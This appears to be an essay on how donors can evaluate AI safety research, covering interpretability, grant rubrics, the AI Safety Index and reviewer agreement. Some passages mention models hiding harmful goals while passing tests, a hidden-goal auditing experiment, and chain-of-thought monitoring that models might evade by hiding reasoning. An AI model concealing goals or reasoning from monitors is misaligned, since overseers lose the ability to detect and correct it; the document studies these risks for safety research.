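The first part is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second part is large when f has many or large non-zero entries, and λ sets how much this matters. Researchers hope that each entry in f, which they call a feature, will then stand for one recognisable idea, such as legal language or Hebrew text.

This research agenda addresses the risk that a model hides harmful knowledge or goals while behaving well in tests. It assumes that large models store ideas in a form its method can separate into features, and that those features include the dangerous ones. Auditors at an AI company would use the method before the company releases a model. The agenda would succeed if the method found something important that simpler methods miss, and researchers should stop pursuing it if simpler methods keep doing just as well.

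In 2022, an evaluator would probably have been doubtful about interpretability research. Larsen expected interpretability to get harder as models grew, but said he would change his mind if he saw an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they got bigger.

In October 2023 Anthropic reported that it had separated the 512 neurons of a tiny language model into thousands of features, most of which people could understand. A month later, Leech's review listed such features among the year's results from ambitious interpretability work. He guessed that about 80 people were working in this area and suspected, with low confidence, that this was enough. At that point a donor could reasonably have paid for research into whether the method worked on larger models.

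In May 2024 Anthropic used the method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started mentioning the bridge in almost every answer. The work partly answered Larsen by showing that the method could run on a large model, but it didn't show that large models were easier to interpret. A donor would probably have been most enthusiastic about the agenda at this time. But the researchers had mainly shown that people could understand many of the features, and nobody had yet shown that auditors could do much with them that they couldn't do with less effort in other ways.

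In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those the detectors had learned from. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, a much simpler detector that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe did better, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

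This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a harm that people can already describe. It is weaker evidence against using them to find harms nobody has thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples to learn from. In the same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which teams of researchers looked for a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that helped them find it. After March 2025, a sensible donor would have stopped funding the method as a detector for known harms, but might have given it less money as a way to discover unknown ones.

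Researchers kept working on interpretability. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of the 2025 review, lists 44 papers, though a count of papers doesn't show that the method is useful. DeepMind's team turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes choosing a concrete safety problem, such as detecting hidden goals, and trying simple tools on it without aiming to understand the entire model. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of this approach, a project starts with a theory of change and then uses a "proxy task" to check whether the tool helps. A partial understanding of the model was enough for one such project, which tried to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. Researchers thus decide in advance what would count as success, a question that was the weak point of the earlier work.

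A donor who relied on a 2024 verdict in 2026 would therefore have missed the most important test of the method. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, saw this as a general obstacle to evaluating the field. In the discussion under Michaël Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), she wrote that research such as mechanistic interpretability can go in and out of fashion within a few years, so each estimate is useful for less time. Evaluators should at least date their published verdicts and name the result that would make them reconsider.

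### Is alignment research easier to check than to produce?

The discussion so far assumes that an evaluator can recognise good alignment research without being able to do it. Researchers debate this mainly because some AI companies hope that AI systems will do alignment research while people check the results. If people can't check the results, that plan is dangerous, and donors should also be less confident in their evaluators.

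Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022, argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation. A scientist can review in a few hours a paper that took months to write, and a football fan can see who won a match without being good at football. Leike knew that an AI might do things that people could not follow. Larsen and Lifland reported that he saw this as the core difficulty of alignment, and that his team's solution was to have other AI systems help people check what an AI had done.

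John Wentworth objected that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. In a standard example from computer science, anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. A safety plan can also be hard to check if it has a flaw that only someone with a deep understanding of the problem would look for. Reviewers without that understanding would approve the plan, no matter how many of them checked it.

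Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) suggests that both can be right about different kinds of research. Some research aims to improve a number, and a reviewer can easily see whether it improved. Ordinary experimental science is harder to check, but reviewers can repeat experiments and look for mistakes. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a system much smarter than people would behave, is the hardest to check, since reviewers may have only other arguments to judge it by.

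Some assumptions behind a research agenda are easier to test than others. Experts disagreed for years about whether the features found by sparse autoencoders were what the models really used. Comparing two detectors on the same requests was much easier, and the result changed DeepMind's plans. Soares's "sharp left turn" hypothesis is much harder to test, and four years of discussion have not settled it.

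In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This shows that well-informed people can reject work that looks complete. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already worked on the same questions, unlike most evaluators who work for donors.

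Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) defined success in terms of ten measurable failures, so a reviewer can check whether the work has succeeded without being a better researcher than the author. Deciding whether those ten failures are the ones that matter still requires conceptual judgement.

An evaluator can similarly separate an agenda's claims into those that an experiment could settle and those that depend on expert judgement. For the invented monitoring group, anyone competent could check the 95% detection rate. Whether AI systems in five years will still write code that a monitor can follow is a matter of opinion, and the evaluator should say whose opinion it is.

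### Verdicts that depend on a worldview

Experts who agree about every experiment can still disagree about which agenda to fund, because they expect different futures. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said he thought a single set of estimates for everyone was doomed. He suggested that an evaluator instead state some assumptions about the world, estimate what another million dollars would achieve if they were true, and then do the same for a few other common sets of assumptions.

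*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, written after about 20 hours of work on how Manifund could help donors, divides much of the field into "guarding" (tests and rules that stop companies from releasing unsafe systems) and "robustness" (techniques that make the systems themselves safer). Donors might prefer guarding if they expect it to make AI companies do the robustness work well, or robustness if they think political change could remove the rules. The author did not rank the six organisations that were seeking donations, and remained pretty unsure how to order them.

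The same approach can rank two agendas, chain-of-thought monitoring and Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of deception. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland listed an early version of this as roughly one person's summer project. Arb Research estimated in its 2025 edition that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people worked on it full time.

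Suppose a donor expects AI to improve steadily and systems similar to today's language models to become dangerous within a few years. This donor should put chain-of-thought monitoring first. Companies can use it now, and it could warn them while they still have time to act. Natural abstractions might be a good idea, but the theory would probably arrive too late. Larsen gave another very theoretical agenda less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, based on a median forecast of about ten years. He said he would be much more optimistic with more time.

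Another donor shares Soares's view that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead and that it will then think in its own concepts. This donor should put natural abstractions first, even if it will probably fail, because it is one of the few agendas that would help in that situation if it worked. Chain-of-thought monitoring comes second, because there would be little to read if the system no longer did its important reasoning in English. In 2022, Larsen had a milder version of this worry, that rewarding a model for its results might push it towards reasoning that people can't follow.

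These donors could agree about every published result on both agendas and still rank them differently. A public evaluation that gave only one ranking would mislead one of them, and a reader might not be able to tell which. If it gave both rankings with reasons, the donors could see that they disagree about how AI will develop and look for evidence on that question. For example, if models started to hide their reasoning when companies trained them harder, the first donor would have a good reason to move some money, even without expecting a sudden leap.

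Evaluators could use conditional verdicts to excuse weak agendas, because almost any agenda looks good if the evaluator can choose which future to assume. To prevent this, evaluators should choose a few worldviews before looking at the agendas and judge every agenda under all of them. Some results matter under every worldview. For example, DeepMind's probe beat the sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and a donor who wants a tool to detect them should consider this result whether they expect AI to improve steadily or suddenly.

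## Scoring organisations with a written rubric

An evaluator who reads a group's papers and tests its assumptions ends up with dozens of separate judgements, which a donor has to turn into one decision. One way to do this is with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score and a rule for combining the scores. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and governments use them to award contracts. In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group that had just run out of money, argued that AI safety funders should use them too.

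### The parts of a rubric

Take the invented group that tests whether one AI system can catch another sabotaging code. A funder might make it a *criterion* that somebody will use the group's results. That alone leaves each reviewer to guess what a good answer looks like, so the funder also describes what earns each score:

| Score | What earns it |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | An AI company has agreed in writing to try the method and has named the detection rate at which it would adopt it |
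| 3 | Security staff at an AI company have read the plan and explained what they would need |
| 1 | The group names a likely user but has not spoken to one |
| 0 | The group names no user |

Without these descriptions, a strict reviewer's 2 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 3, and nobody can tell whether the two disagree about the group or about the scale. The descriptions also let the group challenge a score of 1 by producing a letter from a company's security team.

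The funder then decides how much each criterion counts (its *weight*) and how to combine the scores, usually by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. The funder also needs a procedure for exceptions, because nobody can list everything that matters in advance. For example, a reviewer who wants to fund a group with a low total might have to explain in writing what the rubric missed and persuade one colleague. If reviewers ask for an exception in half of all cases, the funder should change the rubric.

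### Green-Lowe's case

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 depending on how many clients it enrolled in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping clients raise their incomes. For outcomes that nobody could count, HomeBase broke each outcome into parts, gave points for each part and averaged the ratings of independent judges. It then ranked the applications, and the scores were public.

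Federal law required this procedure, but according to Green-Lowe, people from churches, hospitals and private foundations also thought it was normal. Applicants would drive an hour to hear how the scoring worked, and most could tell from their own results whether they were likely to keep their grants.

Green-Lowe argued that a rubric makes a funder decide what it values and then stick to it. A reviewer who wants to favour a likeable applicant has to write down something false, which most people who work at nonprofits find distasteful. Publishing the rubric also lets outsiders criticise it. Because Ability Central, a foundation that serves people with disabilities, had published its rubric, Green-Lowe could object that it gave five times as many points for having disabled people in an organisation's leadership as for showing that the project was needed.

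He wanted donors to set goals, give them weights and add up the points, but to be free to ignore the total after writing down why it was misleading. He also wanted at least some of the scores to rest on things that people could easily agree on, such as the number of papers or meetings per dollar.

Green-Lowe also estimated the cost. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and he put a typical foundation's overhead at 11% to 15%. A twentieth of a 12% overhead would be $600,000 a year, enough to employ a couple of people to work only on rubrics. A smaller donor could hire an analyst for three months for about $50,000. He thought this might make sense for someone giving away as little as $100,000, if the analyst found grants that did twice as much good. But a donor with $100,000 would only break even, because the remaining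 $50,000 would do as much good as the full sum would have done without the analyst. A donor with $1 million would do nearly twice as much good, though Green-Lowe did not test the assumption that an analyst could find grants that much better.

### Five refusals

Green-Lowe's organisation, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. By June 2025 it could no longer pay its staff. He published the replies from five funders to show how little they had told him.

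Open Philanthropy gave the most detail. It thought highly of the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It found the center's lobbying record better than expected, but still not strong enough. It also set an especially high bar for advocacy groups of this legal type, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment. Longview Philanthropy wrote that the center was doing good work, but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection saying it had too many applications to give feedback. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted that they weren't a Washington insider and relied mainly on people who were. Macroscopic Ventures said it had talked to its advisers and decided against a grant.

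None of the five gave a score or a benchmark. Green-Lowe still didn't know how many meetings with officials or changes to bills the funders would have expected for $2 million. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned down the job or directed the center's work toward the right targets.

The letters are good evidence that applicants learn little, but weaker evidence that the funders judged badly. A funder can investigate carefully and still send a vague letter, especially if it doesn't want to offend the applicant. Green-Lowe had a better argument about Longview, which says it makes quantitative predictions about the grants it recommends. He asked how Longview knows which grants to reject if it makes predictions only about the ones it recommends.

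All five funders had refused him, and he wanted more of their money to go to political advocacy, his own line of work. The measures he suggested for his own group, such as meetings with officials, media mentions and edits to bills, are things that advocacy groups produce and most research groups don't. A funder that scored everyone on them would favour advocates before looking at the quality of anyone's work. A funder can therefore introduce a bias through its choice of criteria, and a rubric makes that bias look more objective, though this doesn't refute his argument about procedure.

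### How the funders score applications

Green-Lowe sent his draft to all five funders a week before he published it. Some corrected details, but he stood by his main claim that the funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. Whether that claim is right depends on which criteria count as formal.

Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance proposals. It looked at whether the planned work fitted the applicant's theory of change, whether the applicant had succeeded at similar projects, and whether it made good decisions under uncertainty. It also considered the applicant's awareness of risks, the cost-effectiveness of the budget, and whether the request was the right size for the fund. Open Philanthropy did not describe what would earn a high or low mark on any of these criteria, and it warned that it judged applications "holistically". Green-Lowe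 could connect only three of the six to the letter he got.

The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications on a scale but had no list of criteria. In August 2023 the fund explained that one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9, because donations were low and applications were unusually good. A project that averaged 2.6 would have received a grant in the spring of 2023 but not in August.

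Donors can learn less from a score on this scale than it seems. The managers mainly tried to work out whether an application would pass the threshold, so they scored the obvious cases less precisely. A 4.5 was not necessarily better than a 4, and certainly not three times as good as a 1.5.

The fund did describe what mattered in close cases. In a typical one, a recent graduate of a top university wanted to spend six months on a project that excited their mentor but not the fund. A stronger record or signs of exceptional talent would help this applicant, and evidence of dishonesty would hurt. But each manager decided how much weight to give these factors.

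To show donors what more money would buy, the fund also published examples of grants it would make at different budgets, which were invented but modelled on real applications. One reader, a software developer, commented that the list had partly persuaded them that funding their own work was a bad idea. Green-Lowe hoped for this effect, since an applicant who can see the standard may not need to apply. But the fund told applicants not to tailor their proposals to its list, because it thought a project's success depended heavily on the applicant's own enthusiasm.

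One of its managers told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, though Green-Lowe could point to several foundations that publish theirs. The manager argued more convincingly that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, who would notice different things, and that with one shared rubric they might all make the same mistake. Green-Lowe suggested that such a fund could let each grantmaker publish their own criteria.

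How much varied judgements help also depends on how the funder combines them. If one manager gives an unusual project a 5 and four others give it a 1, the average is 1.8, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have refused the project under any of its thresholds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm allots money on behalf of each recommender separately, so one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded.

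Small grants also justify less paperwork. In the year to March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants, averaging $34,600, while GiveWell's average grant is over $5 million. Green-Lowe agreed that a formal process would not be worthwhile for a funder that gave away only about $1 million a year.

Another obstacle raised in the discussion of his posts was that it is hard to hire grantmakers who understand technical AI safety. Green-Lowe asked whether staff from ordinary foundations could check budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers judged the research. A funder that did this would have to decide which parts of its rubric need a specialist, and that would be useful in any case. Another reader thought Green-Lowe had exaggerated how hard it was to tell whether advocacy had worked, and he agreed that he had spoken too loosely.

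### Practice in 2026

The main funders have not moved much closer to his proposal. Coefficient Giving's faster approval process gives fewer people a chance to notice a bias. *Our grantmaking process*, an undated page from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describes the same −5 to +5 scale, with a threshold probably between 2.5 and 3 and further checks after approval.

According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund's team expected to give 75% of its remaining money to its usual kinds of project and 25% to the Transformative AI Fund. One manager, speaking only for themselves, did not think a lack of "evaluator hours" was the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. The manager cared more about whether people in AI safety would notice important considerations that others had underrated. A rubric doesn't help much with this, because it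 contains only the considerations its designers already knew about.

Green-Lowe had also complained that AI safety grantmakers had almost no grantmaking experience outside the effective altruism movement. EA Funds has since given the Transformative AI Fund a full-time team. Its director, Loïc Watine, has spent 16 years in the wider nonprofit sector, though that work may not have included running grant competitions.

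The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to correct for its evaluators' tastes by adding different evaluators. In its 2026 round, it gave three recommenders on a "Fairness Track" a budget of $2 million to $4 million, and it planned themed rounds for work earlier rounds may have neglected. These changes could reduce a shared bias without a rubric, but rejected applicants would still not learn which standard they had failed to meet.

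The July 2026 essay *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests asking whether an applicant is competent, what their references look like, and how strongly past colleagues endorse them. To turn these questions into a rubric, a funder would still have to decide which references earn a 2 and which earn a 4.

### Choosing weights, and whether to add

A funder that followed Green-Lowe's advice would have to decide how to weight its criteria. Suppose it scores each of two agendas out of 5. Agenda A targets a hugely important problem but will probably fail, while Agenda B targets a less important problem and is more likely to succeed.

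| | Importance | Plausibility | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Agenda B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the funder gives importance a weight of 0.5, plausibility 0.3 and the team 0.2, the totals are:

A: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.7

B: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.5

Suppose a funder compares two agendas, A and B, with weights of 0.5 for importance, 0.3 for plausibility and 0.2 for the team, and A wins. If the funder swaps the weights for importance and plausibility, B wins by 3.7 to 3.1, even though the reviewers haven't changed their minds about either agenda. With the team's weight fixed at 0.2, the two agendas tie when importance has a weight of 0.45 and plausibility has 0.35. Few funders could explain why importance deserves 0.5 and not 0.4, yet that choice decides which agenda gets the money. A funder should therefore try several reasonable sets of weights and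 report whether the winner changes. If it does, the decision is close and needs more investigation.

Multiplying the scores instead gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 for A and 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 for B, so B wins. The case for multiplying is clearest with an agenda that cannot work. Suppose agenda C gets 5 for importance, 0 for plausibility and 5 for its team. Multiplying gives C zero, whereas the first set of weights gives it 3.5, the same as B, even though funding C would achieve nothing.

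Adding scores makes sense when the criteria describe separate benefits. A group that trains newcomers and publishes research can be worth funding for the training even if the research is poor. Adding doesn't suit importance and plausibility, because an agenda has to target a real problem and have some chance of solving it, and even a brilliant team can't make up for a method that is bound to fail.

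But multiplying can also mislead, because it makes a plausibility score of 4 count twice as much as a 2. If reviewers give a 2 to agendas with a 1% chance of success and a 4 to agendas with a 20% chance, the real difference is twentyfold, and the funder would do better to multiply by the probabilities instead of the scores. When the funder multiplies, putting a weight in front of a score doesn't affect the ranking, since it changes every agenda's product by the same factor. To make importance count for more, the funder would have to raise each score to the power of its weight. With the first set of weights, B still wins narrowly, with 3.46 to A's 3.43.

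Multiplying also gives a lot of power to a reviewer who wrongly gives a zero. A compromise is to add the scores but require a minimum on each essential criterion. For example, the funder might refuse every agenda with a plausibility score below 1 unless a reviewer argues successfully for an exception.

### Goodhart's law

A grantmaker told Green-Lowe that one reason to keep targets vague is that if funders score advocacy groups on their meetings with Congress, the groups might book hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people benefit from scoring well on it.

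Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until together they came close to what it wanted. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and that the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. When he scored homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and large enough, so a shelter that improved its score had helped people. He thought that a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant would leave little to gain from cheating, especially if the funder could overrule the result, but that a one-page checklist for a $1 billion grant would encourage it.

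In both of his examples, however, the item on the checklist is a large part of what the evaluator wants. A clean kitchen makes food safer, and a homeless person needs a bed tonight. A paper about AI sabotage doesn't protect anyone until somebody uses it, and a citation is even further from that goal. A better comparison is academic research, which Britain has been scoring at its universities since 1986.

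The UK's current system, the Research Excellence Framework, ran in 2014 and 2021. Panels of academics grade research for originality, significance and rigour on a scale that goes up to four stars, and they also grade its effects outside universities. Public funding bodies use the results to share out about £2 billion a year. In England, four-star work has brought a university four times as much money as three-star work, and two-star work has brought none.

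Researchers adapted to these exercises even before the current system. In 2008 Henk Moed, who studied patterns in scientific publishing, looked at almost 20 years of British papers. When assessors asked for total numbers of publications in 1992, scientists published many more articles. After assessors said they would look at quality, scientists gradually moved to journals whose papers get more citations. In the late 1990s universities got more staff to count as active researchers by having colleagues write more papers together, though the same people did not produce more papers in total.

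Moqi Groen-Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that, shortly before a deadline, British researchers published more papers, but in less influential journals and with fewer citations each.

Universities exploited the rules about staff as well. In the 2014 exercise they could choose which academics to enter and could claim papers a new recruit had written elsewhere. In his 2016 review for the government, the economist Nicholas Stern criticised the incentive this gave them to hire successful researchers just before the deadline. For 2021 the organisers made universities enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, and let a researcher's former employer claim papers too. The number of academics entered rose from about 52,000 to about 76,000.

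The assessors wanted some of these changes. Publishing in better journals is probably an improvement on publishing more papers, and Stern thought that scoring research on its effects outside universities had encouraged academics to engage with the public. The organisers also fixed some bad rules, as Green-Lowe would predict. But they had to wait years for the next round to do so, and universities adapted to each new set of rules.

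A small AI safety group could feel this pressure more strongly than a university, because it may depend on one funder for most of its budget, while a university also has income from students. A funder is therefore safer giving points for things that are hard to fake, such as another laboratory repeating the group's result or a company paying its own engineers to adopt the method.

### The AI Safety Index

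The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card for AI companies, is the nearest thing to a working public rubric in AI safety. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. The index, now in its fourth edition, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its protection for whistleblowers and its plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people.

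The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They gave seven outside experts grading sheets containing the evidence and a description of the standard for each grade. Each expert graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It published the evidence and many of the experts' comments, but kept individual grades confidential.

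The table compares the results with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
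| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from just above 2.3 to just below it. The report's table gives the new grade as C, though the text still gives it as C+. If all seven experts had graded every domain, OpenAI would have received 42 grades, and lowering four of them by one step would have been enough to cause the drop. xAI's fall of 0.52 deserves more attention than a changed letter.

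The overall score is an average, so high grades in some domains can offset a low grade in another. Experts gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, the domain about controlling very advanced AI, but it still came first with an overall C+ because it did better in other domains, including a B+ for sharing information. A reader who thinks no company should pass without a credible plan for controlling its systems has to look at the existential safety grade instead of the overall score.

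The institute set no weights within a domain so that the experts could use their own judgement, and it admits that this makes the grading less consistent. The experts also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found too little evidence to evaluate the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. A rubric for small research groups would have this problem constantly, and should specify in advance whether a lack of evidence earns a zero, a middling score or no score.

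The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against developing superintelligence. A company could take safety seriously and still reasonably refuse to sign.

The institute has kept most of its indicators the same between editions, which makes its scores easier to compare over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities grade companies on how much they disclose, has changed more. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14, so the average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

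### From companies to research groups

An evaluator of research groups could copy much of the institute's procedure. Whatever a group's size, the evaluator could collect the evidence before anyone gives a grade, date it, and let the group add to it. But the 35-question survey would need to be much shorter for a group of five people.

Most of the indicators would not suit AI safety organisations. A research group usually has no commercial model to test for harmful answers and no users whose data it must protect, so it could get a perfect record on both by doing nothing. The nine companies also do roughly the same thing, so experts can hold them to the same standards. A group that studies sabotage and a group that briefs ministers would need different criteria for a 5, and somebody would still have to decide how the two scores compare.

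The Future of Life Institute also grades how responsibly a company behaves. This matters to regulators and customers, but a donor would learn little from it about what a research group could do with more money.

Only one of the 37 indicators is about a company's own technical safety research, and it mainly covers whether the company publishes work relevant to extreme risks. A rubric for a research group would have to be mostly about its research, and reviewers would have to judge the quality of that research.

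## How far reviewers agree and whether their scores predict results

Before relying on a panel's score of 4 out of 5 for a research group, a donor should ask whether another competent panel would also have given about a 4, and whether groups that score 4 go on to do better work than groups that score 3. Panels can agree on scores that don't predict results. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their choices would have little to do with quality.

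Much of the evidence on both questions comes from machine learning conferences and medical research funders, which handle enough papers and applications for researchers to run experiments.

### Two committees judge the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence organised the 2014 programme of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. They picked about a tenth of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

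| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The committees agreed about most papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. But when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to the random rate than to zero.

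The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This may partly be because the choices also depended on what would interest a broad audience. Still, a funder that supports only a few of its applicants should expect similar disagreement.

Beygelzimer and her colleagues showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements had a simpler cause, such as only one committee noticing that a proof was incorrect. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

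The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement slightly, because some authors responded only to the more favourable set of reviews. But in a related survey, even co-authors, who know the work very well, disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly a third of the time.

### Reviewers of medical grants

A grant application describes work that nobody has done yet, so it is closer to what an AI safety funder has to judge than a finished paper is. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They compared the scores and written comments of 43 reviewers on 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The reviewers also had no common way of turning strengths and weaknesses into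 a score, so two reviewers could list similar faults and give quite different scores despite having the same instructions.

This result is less bad than it sounds because the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so all of them were probably good, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero*. Reviewers agree less when applications are similar in quality, just as two people guessing heights by eye will agree closely about a crowd of adults and children but hardly at all about ten adults of nearly the same height. Erosheva and her colleagues found moderate agreement on 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, but when they kept only the best-scoring two thirds, their estimate of agreement fell to about zero.

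Reviewers therefore seem better at recognising weak applications than at ranking good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found that pairs of reviewers agreed more often about whether the poorer applications deserved funding (81–82% of cases) than about the top-scoring ones (33–35%). Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

### How many reviewers are enough?

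*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely independent reviewers agree when they score the same application. Statisticians define it as the share, ρ, of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If ρ is 0.3 for a single reviewer, 30% of the variation comes from the applications and 70% from the reviewers' strictness, tastes and mistakes.

Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers keeps the applications' part of the variation the same and divides the reviewers' part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

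ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is called the Spearman–Brown formula. With a ρ of 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.56 and five reach 0.68. Nine reviewers get to 0.79, so a funder needs ten to pass 0.8.

A ρ of 0.3 is, if anything, too high. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026, *Why do reviewers disagree?*) analysed about 89,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found values of 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application. They would have needed 8 to 14 for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability.

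The formula also helps a donor decide when a difference between two averages means anything. Suppose that single scores have a standard deviation of one point and that ρ is 0.3. The average of three reviewers will then typically be off by about half a point. If the Long-Term Future Fund's scores were this noisy, the difference between a 2.5 and a 2.9, two of its past thresholds, could easily depend on which managers had read the application. (The fund's real reliability may be higher or lower.)

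### When all the reviewers make the same mistake

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If they share a bias, adding more reviewers makes the score more consistent but doesn't remove the bias.

For example, suppose that in a ρ of 0.3, 0.2 comes from the real quality of the applications and 0.1 from a fashion that all the reviewers follow, such as a liking for interpretability. Ten reviewers still reach a reliability of 0.81, so a donor who looked only at the reliability would think the panel was excellent. But real quality accounts for only 54% of the variation in their average score, and adding more reviewers could not raise this above 67%.

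Shared blind spots are a serious problem in AI safety because the field is small. Reviewers may have trained on the same programmes, worked for the same few organisations or taken money from the same funder. The outside academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 may have shared a blind spot. A funder would probably learn more from three reviewers with different backgrounds than from ten former colleagues.

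The same applies to AI reviewers. A funder can cheaply get a hundred reviews of an application from one model, but any bias from the model's training will affect all of them. Using models from several companies might help, although they may have been trained on much of the same text. To judge an AI reviewer, a funder would have to compare its scores with later results, as it should for a human reviewer.

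### Do higher scores lead to better research?

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict results, using 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same year and the same type of review panel, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, experience and university. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer later patents. So the reviewers had noticed something in the applications that an applicant's CV didn't show.

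Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores of 20 or better. They argued that this range was the relevant one because the NIH by then seldom funded grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations.

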